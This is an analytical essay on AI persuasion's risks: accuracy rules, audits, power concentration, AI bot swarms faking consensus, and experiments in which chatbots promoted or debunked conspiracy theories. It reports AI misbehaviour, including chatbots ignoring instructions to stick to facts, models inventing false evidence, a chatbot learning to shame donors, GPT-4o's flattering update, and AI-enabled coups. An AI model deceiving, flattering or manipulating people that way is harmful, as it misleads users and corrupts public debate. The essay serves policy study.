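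No experiment has tested any of these explanations directly. There is some evidence for a simpler one, that fewer people took in the labels in the bookshop. Almost everyone in the political study remembered the AI label, whereas the average detection score in the labelled bookshop was only 35%. But the results aren't directly comparable, because remembering a label is easier than naming the books that carried one. Researchers could learn more by showing a chatbot's sales instructions to half the customers of the same shop.

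### Accuracy rules, audits and assistants that check claims

Developers or regulators could require persuasive chatbots to be accurate. This would be worthwhile even if it made them no less persuasive, because people are better off changing their minds for true reasons than for invented ones. There is some evidence that this is feasible, since the researchers in the election experiments used an AI model to check the chatbots' claims. A company could run a similar check before sending each message, instead of relying on instructions to stick to facts, which those chatbots didn't always follow.

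A rule requiring accuracy might not reduce persuasion much, since false claims don't seem to persuade better than true ones. In the contest with debaters, a typical AI conversation contained 37 claims. If a checker deleted a third of them, about 25 would remain, twice as many as the AI made when it was slowed down and tied with coached debaters. The rule would also still allow an AI to present only the true facts that favour one side.

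Independent audits could address some of what accuracy rules miss. Academics and the UK's AI Security Institute have already measured the persuasiveness of commercial models from outside, so this part of an audit is practical. Finding a hidden instruction to favour a sponsor is harder, because an auditor would need the company's internal records. Existing commitments don't include that access. OpenAI offers outside evaluation of the capabilities it tracks, which no longer include persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want statements of intent to be binding and auditable, because otherwise a campaign could write a misleading one. There is no evidence yet on whether audits make chatbots less manipulative.

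The most ambitious proposal is to give people their own AI assistant that follows a conversation, checks the claims and points out opposing arguments. Unlike a person, it could keep up with a chatbot that makes a new claim every 23 seconds. No published experiment seems to have tested whether such an assistant protects people from another AI trying to persuade them. The indirect evidence is that AI models can check claims fairly well and that conversations with them can reduce belief in conspiracy theories.

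An assistant that checks another chatbot's claims might not need to be very persuasive, if a short general warning can already halve the effect. But people would have to switch the assistant on, and those who know least about a topic may be the least likely to think they need it. Its provider would also need to have no stake in the answer, so a company that earns commission on dishwashers shouldn't provide the assistant that checks claims about them.

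## Who gains power when persuasion is automated

The sixth premise in the case for concern is that wide use of automated persuasion will shift power and harm public debate. Shifts of power are hard to measure because they happen slowly and have many causes. Most arguments about them are therefore theoretical, and experiments on AI persuasion support only some of the steps in those arguments.

### Harm without an accident or a culprit

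*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) distinguishes structural risk from the more familiar risks of accidents, in which a system behaves in a way nobody intended, and misuse, in which someone uses a system unethically. Structural risk is the risk of harm that arises because a technology changes the incentives and the balance of power among many people. The paper gives the example of railways before the First World War, whose interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Many historians think this helped turn a crisis into a war, even though the trains ran as planned.

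Persuasion can go wrong in all three ways:

- **Accident:** A charity's fundraising chatbot learns to shame donors, which nobody at the charity wanted.
- **Misuse:** A consultant uses a fake Joe Biden voice to tell people not to vote, as in New Hampshire.
- **Structural risk:** Every party adopts an honest, well-tested chatbot because its rivals have one. Elections then depend more on who can pay for conversations, and parties without rich donors win less often.

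Zwetsloot and Dafoe identify a structural risk by asking whether the danger would remain if one person or organisation behaved differently. A more careful charity or a more honest consultant would have prevented the harm in the first two examples. In the third, a party that gave up its chatbot would probably just lose more often, as in the contest model.

Many real cases combine more than one kind of risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a fatal crash in 2018 involving one of Uber's self-driving cars. The car detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared it would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. Commercial pressure was therefore part of the cause of what looked like a technical accident. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update had a similar mix of causes, though it was much less serious. Better testing can prevent some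 accidents, and punishment can deter some misuse, but reducing a structural risk usually requires rules that apply to all competitors at once.

### Three ways to concentrate power

Automated persuasion could concentrate power in three ways, and the evidence for each is limited.

| Route | Who would gain | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buying more and better persuasion | Rich campaigns, companies and states | AI persuades well in experiments, but the claim that the rich gain most is theory |
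| Deciding what models will argue for | AI developers | Training changes how persuasive a model is, but the effect on power is theory |
| Replacing human campaigners | Political leaders | Theory alone |

#### Richer users

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those who already have the most resources could gain influence. Since AI was more persuasive than both professionals and ordinary people, a rich campaign could replace its professional persuaders with AI in text conversations.

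Money may not buy a much more persuasive model, since the right training made a small open-source model as persuasive as far larger ones. A rich campaign's main advantage is more likely to be the number of conversations it can pay for.

An invented example shows how AI could affect this advantage. A large campaign has $1 million and a small group has $20,000. Each pays $3 to get someone into a conversation. With human staff, each organisation must first spend $15,000 on hiring and training, and each conversation then costs another $5 in wages. With AI, each conversation costs 5 cents instead of the $5 in wages.

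| Persuader | Large campaign's conversations | Small group's conversations | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human staff | 123,000 | 625 | 197 to 1 |
| Ready-made AI | 328,000 | 6,600 | 50 to 1 |
| AI that first needs $15,000 of special training | 323,000 | 1,600 | 197 to 1 |

Ready-made AI helps the small group more in relative terms because it removes the cost of getting started. But the large campaign can still hold at least 50 times as many conversations, because its budget is 50 times as large, and its lead in the number of conversations more than doubles. If the large campaign soon runs out of persuadable voters, additional conversations become less useful to it, and the small group benefits more from AI.

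#### The companies that supply the models

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if every campaign could afford the best model, its developer could gain power by deciding what it will argue for. Suppose the developer lets the model argue for closing a city centre to cars but not against it. Opponents of the closure might have to pay canvassers, who had only about half as much effect per conversation in the experiments.

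A rule that treats everyone alike can also have unequal effects. If a developer bans all political campaigning with its model, a national party can download and train another one, but a candidate for the local council may not know how.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a more extreme version of supplier power. If advanced AI continues to require huge investment and secret knowledge, a few companies could control a large part of the world's cognitive work. They could harm a firm they disliked by denying it access to essential applications, or in effect go on strike against a whole country. Carvalho presents this as unlikely but very bad if it happened, and says it depends on how easily competitors can catch up with the leading models. In persuasion, competitors seem to catch up fairly easily, judging by the small open-source model.

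A refusal is also easy to notice, but a model that agrees to argue for both sides and does a worse job for one is harder to detect. Trials with paid participants could measure the difference, but researchers would still have to work out whether the developer had caused it, since one side might have better arguments. Comparing several developers' models on the same question would help. Even then, a difference might be unintentional, like the higher number of false claims from bots that argued for right-leaning candidates in the election experiments.

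#### Leaders who no longer need campaigners

In the third route, people lose influence over institutions that no longer need them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments, economies and cultures serve people partly because they can't function without them. People influence a state by voting, but also because it needs them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and they can refuse to cooperate. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect ordinary competition to push institutions to replace people with AI, so that people gradually lose this influence without any AI system seizing power.

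They make a similar argument about ideologies. Ideologies that badly harmed their followers have tended to disappear because they needed healthy communities to keep them going. If AI systems can spread an ideology without human followers, it could do more harm before it dies out.

The same reasoning applies to campaigners. Suppose a party leader needs 120,000 conversations with voters. If a volunteer can hold 12 in an evening and works ten evenings, the leader needs 1,000 volunteers. If a third of them quit when the leader asks them to repeat a lie, the campaign loses 40,000 conversations. An AI system could hold all 120,000 for about $6,000 in running costs, and the leader would need only a few people to set it up.

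Even dictators rely on other people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that a leader could replace human staff with AI systems loyal only to him and use them for propaganda, censorship and surveillance. It also warns that a few officials or executives could get exclusive access to superhuman persuasion. The paper says these dangers require AI far more capable than the systems available when it was published.

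Campaigners may not restrain leaders much. The Chinese operation against Sanae Takaichi was part of work that reportedly involved hundreds of staff, so finding willing propagandists doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. Volunteers can do things a chatbot can't, such as persuading friends who already trust them. An elected leader who replaces every campaigner still has to win over the voters.

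AI systems can also refuse, as ChatGPT did in that case. If leaders rely on commercial models, the power to refuse passes from thousands of campaigners to a few companies. But if they download models and train them to obey, there may be nobody outside their own staff who can refuse.

### Why a ruler might want a divided public

Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, asks what level of public support a ruling elite would choose if it could pay to change people's opinions. The paper is a mathematical model and doesn't test its predictions on real societies. In its simplest version, with one elite and two years, it works as follows:

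1. The elite can carry out a policy only if at least half the public supports it.
2. The elite can pay to raise or lower that support. Each additional point costs more than the one before.
3. Next year, circumstances may change so that the elite wants the opposite policy. It knows how likely this is, but not whether it will happen.
4. The elite chooses this year's level of support with both years in mind.

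The elite doesn't have to be selfish. A well-meaning government might want to reverse a policy because the facts have changed.

Kunievsky's numerical examples assume that the cost of shifting opinion grows with the square of the distance it moves. If 51% of people support a policy, the elite can reverse it by moving opinion 1 point, to 50%. If 80% support it, the elite must move opinion 30 points, which costs 900 (30 × 30) times as much. Even if every point cost the same, the larger shift would cost 30 times as much.

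Suppose 80% of residents support closing the city centre to cars. The city government also wants closure this year, but there is a 50% chance it will want the opposite next year. Getting its way is worth $10 million a year. The table shows the government's expected gain next year, after all persuasion costs, if it leaves support at 80% or lowers it to 70% in advance. Closure goes ahead this year at either level of support.

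| Cost of moving opinion by one point | Leave support at 80% | Lower support to 70% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $20,000 | $5 million | $4 million |
| $10,000 | $5.5 million | $7 million |

At the higher price, moving opinion from 80% to 50% would cost $18 million, more than the policy is worth. The government would do best to leave opinion alone and accept that it might be stuck with closure. At the lower price, it does better to spend $1 million this year lowering support for its own policy to 70%, because that reduces the cost of a later reversal from $9 million to $4 million.

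Kunievsky proves more generally that a single elite that rules indefinitely either leaves opinion where it is or moves it towards an even split. Once opinion reaches 50%, the elite keeps it there. If most people oppose what the elite wants, it pays for just enough support to get its way, because any more would cost money now and make a later reversal more expensive.

Kunievsky also concludes that cheaper persuasion speeds up the move towards an even split. A limitation of the proof is its assumption that the value of being well placed in future years does not depend on the cost of persuasion. If persuasion will also be cheaper next year, the elite has less need to prepare. In the example, lowering support in advance gains the government $1.5 million when the first point costs $10,000, but only $150,000 when it costs $1,000. Kunievsky's numerical results, which recalculate those future values,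 still show faster movement at lower costs. But when persuasion is very cheap, even a small risk of embarrassment could stop an elite from shifting opinion in advance.

#### Two elites that take turns

In a second version, two elites alternate in power and always want opposite policies. An even split in public opinion is now risky for the elite in power because its rival can easily reverse the policy next year. The elite in power may prefer what Kunievsky calls a "semi-lock", a majority just large enough that reversing that majority would cost the rival as much as the policy is worth.

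The next table keeps the value of the policy at $10 million. It shows how large this majority must be and how much reaching it would cost if support for closure starts at 65%.

| Cost of moving opinion by one point | Majority needed | Cost of reaching it from 65% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $100,000 | 60% | Nothing |
| $25,000 | 70% | $0.6 million |
| $10,000 | 82% | $2.8 million |
| $4,000 | 100% | $4.9 million |
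| Less than $4,000 | No majority is large enough | Impossible |

Cheaper persuasion makes a policy more expensive to protect, because the rival can use it too. If the price of persuasion fell below $4,000, even unanimous support wouldn't deter the rival. Similarly, in Kunievsky's simulations of a long rivalry, the elites may preserve large majorities when persuasion is expensive, but opinion moves towards an even split when it is cheap. At prices in between, competition can make society more or less divided, depending on where opinion starts and how likely each elite is to want each policy.

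#### What the model leaves out

The most serious problem is that opinions in the model stay where the elite puts them until somebody pays to move them again, whereas the effects of real persuasion fade. In the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, only 14% of AI's effect remained after five to ten months. If a campaign cut support from 80% to 70% and its effect faded at that rate, support would be back at almost 79% by the time the government wanted to reverse its policy. The government could repeat the campaign, but it would have much less reason to prepare in advance.

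Another problem is that "polarization" in the model means only that opinion is close to evenly split, although Kunievsky acknowledges that other researchers define it differently. A town that splits 51 to 49 over a roundabout isn't polarized in the everyday sense if nobody cares much about it. An elite that wanted to change opinion easily would probably prefer such a town to one with two hostile camps, because people with firm views are harder to persuade. The model may therefore better support the claim that elites would want people to hold weak opinions than the claim that they would want people to hold angry ones.

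The model also assumes that the elite knows public opinion exactly. A real government aiming for 51% support could end up with 48%, so it would want a margin for error. In the model, only the elite in power can change opinion, whereas in reality opponents and newspapers argue back. An elite might also reverse course more easily by building loyalty to its leader, so that supporters accept whichever policy the leader chooses.

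The advantage of an even split also depends on how often the elite expects to change its mind. If the chance of wanting the opposite policy next year were 10% instead of 50%, the city government would lower support only from 80% to about 77%. Most governments probably expect to reverse their main policies less often than every other year.

Persuasive AI can also reduce division. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments with representative American samples in which chatbots reduced political polarisation. This doesn't contradict the model, which is about what rulers would want to do.

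### How automation could spread power

Cheap persuasion could also weaken those who are already powerful. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that it could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. Large organisations already have lobbyists, press officers and fundraisers, so they may gain less from persuasive AI than a tenants' group that has never had such staff.

The case that automated persuasion helps people with little power is strongest where someone is already obliged to listen to them. A tenant who appeals against a rent increase doesn't need an advertising budget, because the tribunal has to read what she sends. An AI system can find the relevant facts, put her case clearly and answer the landlord's objections. The landlord may have a good lawyer, but she is probably at less of a disadvantage with an AI system than with no help at all. The same applies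 to a patient appealing to an insurer, or a resident responding to a planning application.

Small charities have a similar advantage with people who already visit their websites or answer their emails. The experiment with professional canvassers suggests that AI could raise money from these people, at least in small amounts. A charity that nobody has heard of would still have to pay to find an audience.

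These benefits are as hypothetical as most of the dangers. The experiments show that AI can make a good case to people who are listening, but not that small organisations gain influence relative to large ones when both can use it.

### What would decide the outcome

Who gains power from automated persuasion depends more on how much an organisation must spend before its first conversation than on the price of each conversation. If a ready-made assistant persuades nearly as well as a specially trained one, automation removes a barrier for small groups. But if the best results require private data, constant testing and specialist staff, rich organisations will keep their advantage even when each conversation costs almost nothing.

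Access to audiences probably matters more than access to the most persuasive models. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that digital content varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is. They also expect platforms to tighten their checks on who can contact people as AI becomes more powerful. These checks could stop a foreign network of fake accounts, but they could also favour established organisations, which can prove who they are and pay any fees. Companies that run popular assistants already have an audience, so they could gain influence even if everyone else had equally good models.

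Downloadable models weaken suppliers because a campaign can switch to a model that doesn't refuse its requests. They also help a ruler who wants AI to produce propaganda on command, because no company can withdraw the model. Keeping models closed has the opposite effects, and it concentrates power most if one company is far ahead of the others.

A law could instead require companies to let their models argue for any lawful position, but a regulator would have to decide whether they did so fairly. Kulveit and colleagues warn that asking the state to protect people from harmful AI influence on culture could give it too much power over what they see and say. The danger would be greatest under a government that already wanted to silence its critics.

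Researchers could look for signs of either outcome in ordinary records. If automation spreads power, small charities should receive a growing share of donations after they adopt AI, and tenants without lawyers should win more of their appeals. If it concentrates power, the largest organisations should widen their lead as persuasion gets cheaper. Neither change would prove that AI caused it, but comparing places or sectors that adopted AI at different times would give better evidence than any of the models above.

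## Effects on public debate, trust and belief

The other half of the sixth premise is that wide use of automated persuasion will harm public debate. It could do so even if few people changed their minds, because debate depends on people being able to check claims, learn what others really think and tell which sources deserve trust.

### More claims than anyone can check

Kreps and Kriner (2023), in *How AI Threatens Democracy*, warned that generative AI could flood the media, the internet and even personal correspondence, and confuse voters and officials. Producing a claim with AI costs almost nothing, but a person still needs time to check it. If fact-checkers can review 20 claims a day and campaigns make 100, they can check a fifth of them. If AI raises the number to 1,000, they can check only one in fifty. False claims then circulate for longer, and some people vote or donate before a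 correction appears.

The best figures on how AI-generated videos get corrected come from Community Notes, the system on X in which volunteers write corrections and other volunteers rate them. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) found that the first note on an AI-generated video typically arrived 11.3 hours after the post, compared with 9.1 hours for other videos. But once somebody had written a note, AI-generated videos were more likely to get one that raters agreed on (36%, against about 30% for other videos). The two-hour difference matters because many posts get most of their views on the first day, but it doesn't mean the system has failed. The figures don't show how many false posts never got a note.

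Some arguments mislead without making false claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had GPT-4o argue for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, it picked suggestive facts and left out the context. It still raised belief in the theories by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale, though 6% of its claims were clearly false.

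The main objection is that most claims don't need checking because hardly anyone sees them. AI also makes checking faster. Costello and colleagues had an AI model rate 95,707 claims from their first three experiments. At five minutes per claim, one person would have needed about four years of full-time work to rate them.

Cheap fact-checking doesn't help people who never receive the corrections. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, note that a false claim can pass from social media to radio, the most widely used news source in one survey of 38 African countries, while the correction stays online. They also cite research from Ethiopia and Mali, where political pressure and a lack of reliable sources lead fact-checkers to avoid sensitive claims. An AI model that checks claims faster wouldn't remove that pressure or provide the missing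 sources.

If fact-checking is falling behind, the share of widely read false claims that are still uncorrected after a day should rise as AI content grows. Nobody seems to have tracked that share over time.

### False impressions of agreement

People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) warns that networks of AI accounts could exploit this. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep their identities and memories, work towards a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can operate on several platforms. Older bots mostly repeated one message on a schedule, which made them easier to detect.

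A swarm of AI-run accounts would join many communities and learn how their members talk. The accounts would then express the same opinion in different words and like each other's posts. This would look like agreement among people with nothing else in common, and some readers would adopt the opinion and repeat it.

Agreement among commenters is weaker evidence when their views aren't independent, as an invented example shows. A resident has no idea whether closing the city centre to cars would reduce traffic. She finds 20 comments from people who say they have looked into it, and 14 say it would. If the commenters reached their conclusions separately, and such people are right 60% of the time, she should be about 96% confident that it would. But if one operator wrote 10 of those 14 comments, the genuine ones are 4 yes and 6 no, and she should be only 31% confident.

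#### Whether such swarms exist

Networks of fake accounts have used AI. In Salon's *Swarms of AI bots are threatening democracy* (2026), the computer scientist Filippo Menczer, a co-author of the *Science* article, says his team found more than a thousand such accounts promoting cryptocurrency scams on Twitter in 2023. The team found them only because some had posted ChatGPT's refusals by mistake. Bot-detection software couldn't tell the accounts from human ones. Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst, in *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, call the danger "not hypothetical" and cite a Russia-linked network of 968 AI-assisted accounts that the US Justice Department disrupted in 2024.

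However, a network that uses AI to write posts isn't necessarily a swarm. In the October 2026 paper about Africa, Schroeder, Kunst and their colleagues say there is no clear evidence yet of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect teams of people assisted by AI to be the more immediate problem, which fits the influence operations that AI companies have exposed.

The strongest reason to doubt that such operations have much effect is that they may not reach many people. The *Science* article itself cites Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, where 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. According to the article, AI could overcome the cost and slowness of human-run operations, but a faster operation could still mostly reach people who already agree with it. However, Menczer's team found accounts that had tricked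 Twitter's recommendation algorithm into showing their posts to more people by replying to each other, so a network can sometimes increase its own reach.

Inventing poll results is another, easier way to fake public opinion. *Synthetic everything is warping America* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a polling firm confessed in August 2026 to inventing survey results in two prominent American races. If newspapers repeat an invented poll, it could mislead more people than thousands of fake accounts.

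Some fabricated content may be meant for AI models rather than people. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites that are awkward to use and have few human visitors. Schroeder and colleagues infer that the sites are mainly meant to be picked up by the software that collects training data for AI models, so that future chatbots will repeat their stories. The sites' design is decent evidence of this aim, but it doesn't show how much any chatbot's answers have changed.

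Two findings together would show false agreement working at scale: a network whose software changed its messages in response to readers without a person directing it, and a survey showing that people exposed to that network overestimated support for its position. Nobody appears to have published either for a real campaign. The lack of published findings is weaker evidence against this effect than it would have been a few years ago because, according to Menczer, researchers have lost access to the platform data they would need.

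### Loss of trust in honest sources

Automated persuasion could also harm people who speak honestly. A reader loses little by trusting strangers' posts if one in twenty is fake, but if half are fake and she can't tell which, she has good reason to ignore them all, including a real complaint from a tenants' group. Politicians can exploit this doubt by dismissing genuine recordings as AI-generated.

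Schroeder and colleagues expect readers and ranking algorithms to fall back on fame, follower counts and verification badges, which would favour celebrities and established politicians over ordinary people. A co-author makes the same prediction in UBC News' *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026). Some operators might want to be caught, because exposure spreads distrust. People might also start accusing their opponents of being bots.

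Simon argues in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* that trust matters more than direct persuasion. He thinks AI will have little influence on elections in the near future. He worries more about ordinary use of AI by governments, parties, platforms and news organisations. People in many countries already dislike this use and expect AI to make these institutions worse. If they conclude that the news has become unreliable or that politicians use AI to rig elections, they may stop accepting election results, even if those beliefs are largely false.

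This argument is convincing on one point, that an election can lose legitimacy without a single vote changing. It also implies that people who write about AI persuasion could do some of the damage by exaggerating their warnings. But Simon's essay contains no measurements of trust over time. He acknowledges that trust was already low or falling in many countries, so a further fall wouldn't by itself show that AI was responsible. He also considers elected leaders who ignore the law a much bigger threat to democracy than persuasive AI.

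The experiments instead suggest that people trust AI too readily. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, trust in generative AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after a chatbot had argued for a conspiracy theory, and by 0.37 after one had argued against it. The difference isn't robust, because when the researchers combined all four experiments, trust was slightly higher after the debunking conversations. Still, being misled did not make people distrust AI in the short run.

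Falling trust isn't always bad. A reader who stops believing anonymous accounts and subscribes to a good newspaper is better informed, and Schroeder and colleagues mention such a return to professional journalism as a possible benefit. A general survey question about trust therefore can't show whether a decline is harmful. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people for several years, measure their trust in accurate and inaccurate sources separately, and see whether trust in the accurate ones fell most among people who saw the most AI content. No published study seems to have done this.

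### Groups that hold on to their members

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes warns that AI could gradually make the success of ideologies depend more on how hard their followers promote them and less on whether they are true. Religions and political movements that work hardest to recruit and keep members tend to grow. Today they lose many people because children rebel, teachers add their own opinions, and evidence contradicts false beliefs. An AI tutor or companion that patiently defended a group's beliefs could reduce all of these losses.

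Small improvements in passing on beliefs compound over generations. If 70% of children keep their parents' beliefs, 34% of families still hold them after three generations, compared with 86% if 95% of children keep them.

In Barnes's account, fear then makes the problem worse, because parents on each side who think the other side's AI could manipulate their children let them use only approved systems. In the extreme case, groups become almost completely isolated from each other, or an authoritarian state becomes permanent because nobody learns to question it. Either outcome would make it harder for societies to correct their moral mistakes or cooperate on dangerous technologies.

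There is probably demand for such tools. Barnes cites 2016 surveys in which about 25% of people in Britain and 40% in the United States said they would be unhappy if their child married someone from the opposing party. Governments have also adjusted chatbots to fit an ideology. In 2017, two Chinese chatbots went offline after criticising the Communist Party and came back with changes to stop them doing it again.

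Barnes sketches several possible futures. In the middle one, after ten years, AI tutors are not much better at indoctrination than existing teachers and textbooks, and about 1% of people have given money to a small AI-promoted cult or regularly chat with its AI. In the optimistic one, state propaganda is so clumsy that people make fun of it. Barnes also notes that past fears about declining public reasoning have mostly proved wrong, and that some strange beliefs signal group membership and people rarely act on them.

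Another reason for doubt is that groups already keep most of their members in the short term. By Barnes's figures, only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, so there was little switching for AI to prevent. The larger risk is probably to children, whose views are less settled. Most of the effect of a single AI conversation fades, but a tutor that a child talks to every day could keep renewing it.

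Kokotajlo quotes another writer's suggestion of how distrust could feed this process. If listening to arguments became dangerous, people might stop weighing them and look only for hard-to-fake signs that the speaker belongs to their own group. Kokotajlo himself expected persuasion tools to make public reasoning somewhat worse, but not to drive the world insane, and nothing observed since 2020 clearly contradicts him.

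Researchers could test this idea by comparing similar schools or congregations that adopt AI tutors at different times. If Barnes is right, the early adopters should keep more of their young people, and their members' beliefs should change less from one generation to the next. Nobody has made this comparison, and AI tutors haven't existed long enough for anyone to do it properly.

### Conversations that correct false beliefs

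AI persuasion can also make people's beliefs more accurate. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20% on average. The effect had not faded two months later. Until then, many researchers had thought that evidence rarely changed conspiracy believers' minds.

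Old conspiracy theories are fairly easy for an AI model to argue against, because its training data includes decades of rebuttals. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) studied new ones in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Some participants who believed in a conspiracy about the event talked to a chatbot that argued against it. Others read a list of known facts or chatted about something unrelated.

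Compared with the unrelated chat, the debunking conversation reduced belief by 7.0 points on a 100-point scale after the Trump shooting and 7.5 points after Kirk's death. Compared with the list of facts, it reduced belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points. Because so little was known about the Trump gunman, the chatbot relied less on evidence than it does with old theories, and more on urging caution and asking questions.

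It is less clear whether these conversations protect people against new conspiracy theories. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, participants who had talked to the debunking chatbot had about half the odds of believing that the truth would stay hidden from most people. But after an attack on a church in Michigan in 2025, those who had discussed Kirk's death with the chatbot were no less likely than the others to suspect a conspiracy. They scored 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs, though this difference was barely distinguishable from chance.

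#### The same models can promote conspiracy theories

The experiments in which chatbots argued both sides involved 3,996 Americans. Each chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and was randomly assigned a chatbot that argued for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale for most of the versions tested.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
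| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o as sold | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

There was no control group, but in earlier studies of this kind, people who chatted about something else hardly changed their beliefs. On average, then, the chatbots had no clear advantage when arguing for the truth. The researchers had allowed all of these models except the one in the third row to invent evidence, and the models differed greatly in how much they did. When they argued for conspiracy theories, 89% of Gemini's claims were false, compared with 41% of Claude's, yet Claude's average effect was larger.

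Several of the results are more encouraging. Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds without clearly weakening its ability to debunk them. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against conspiracy theories even when instructed to promote them, so belief fell by 14 points. Developers can therefore build models that favour the truth, though three of the four newer models didn't behave this way. When a chatbot told participants it had misled which of its claims were false, their belief fell below its starting level, although a persuader outside the study would have no reason to send such a correction.

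Costello and colleagues also asked people to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they were to share it. After a debunking conversation, the proportion who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points. The largest rise after a conversation promoting it was 8.8 points. People seem to be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately suspect. The *Science* article predicts the opposite pattern online, because platforms reward outrage and honest groups won't use deception. Both could be true, since the experiment measured people's willingness to post, not how widely an algorithm would spread the posts, which were never published.

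#### Agreement and better information

Chatbots reduced political polarisation in Walter's experiments, and mixing AI into a group may have a similar effect. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants in small networks chose and revised statements on a divisive topic over eight rounds. Networks that were half human and half AI ended up less polarised than all-human ones. The researchers call the result preliminary.

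People may disagree less because they have all moved towards the view an AI's output favours, without being better informed. In a simulation described in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), an AI model edited users' posts about abortion, and its edits leaned towards support. The more users adopted the model, the more supportive the network's average opinion became.

### What AI persuasion replaces

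Whether automated persuasion makes public debate better or worse depends on what people would have read or heard without it, and existing debate is far from ideal. Campaign leaflets leave out inconvenient facts, and 30-second advertisements attack opponents. Schroeder and colleagues, who are very worried about AI, write that domestic political elites are often among the most prolific sources of misleading information.

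Suppose a campaign's leaflet about the city centre makes 10 claims, 4 of them false, and its chatbot makes 37, about 7 of them false. A resident who talks to the chatbot instead of reading the leaflet hears more false claims, but they make up about 20% of the total rather than 40%. She also hears about 30 true claims instead of 6, and she can ask questions. She is probably better informed overall, unless the campaign has chosen the true claims so selectively that they mislead her too.

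The comparison changes if the chatbot replaces a careful newspaper article or a talk with a knowledgeable neighbour, and again if it replaces nothing, as when a campaign texts people no canvasser would have visited. Some of those people would otherwise not have thought about the issue, so the conversation could give them their first real information about it or their first false beliefs.

The experiments on conspiracy theories can't show AI's overall effect on public knowledge because they compare a conversation with an AI to an unrelated chat, a list of facts or the opposite argument. Outside a study, people might have searched the web, asked a friend or done nothing. A better test would be to give randomly chosen voters access to an assistant for a whole election campaign, record what they stopped reading, and check at the end how many true and false statements about the candidates they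 and a control group believed. Researchers could repeat the test with a campaign's own chatbot. No published study appears to have measured what either kind of system replaces.
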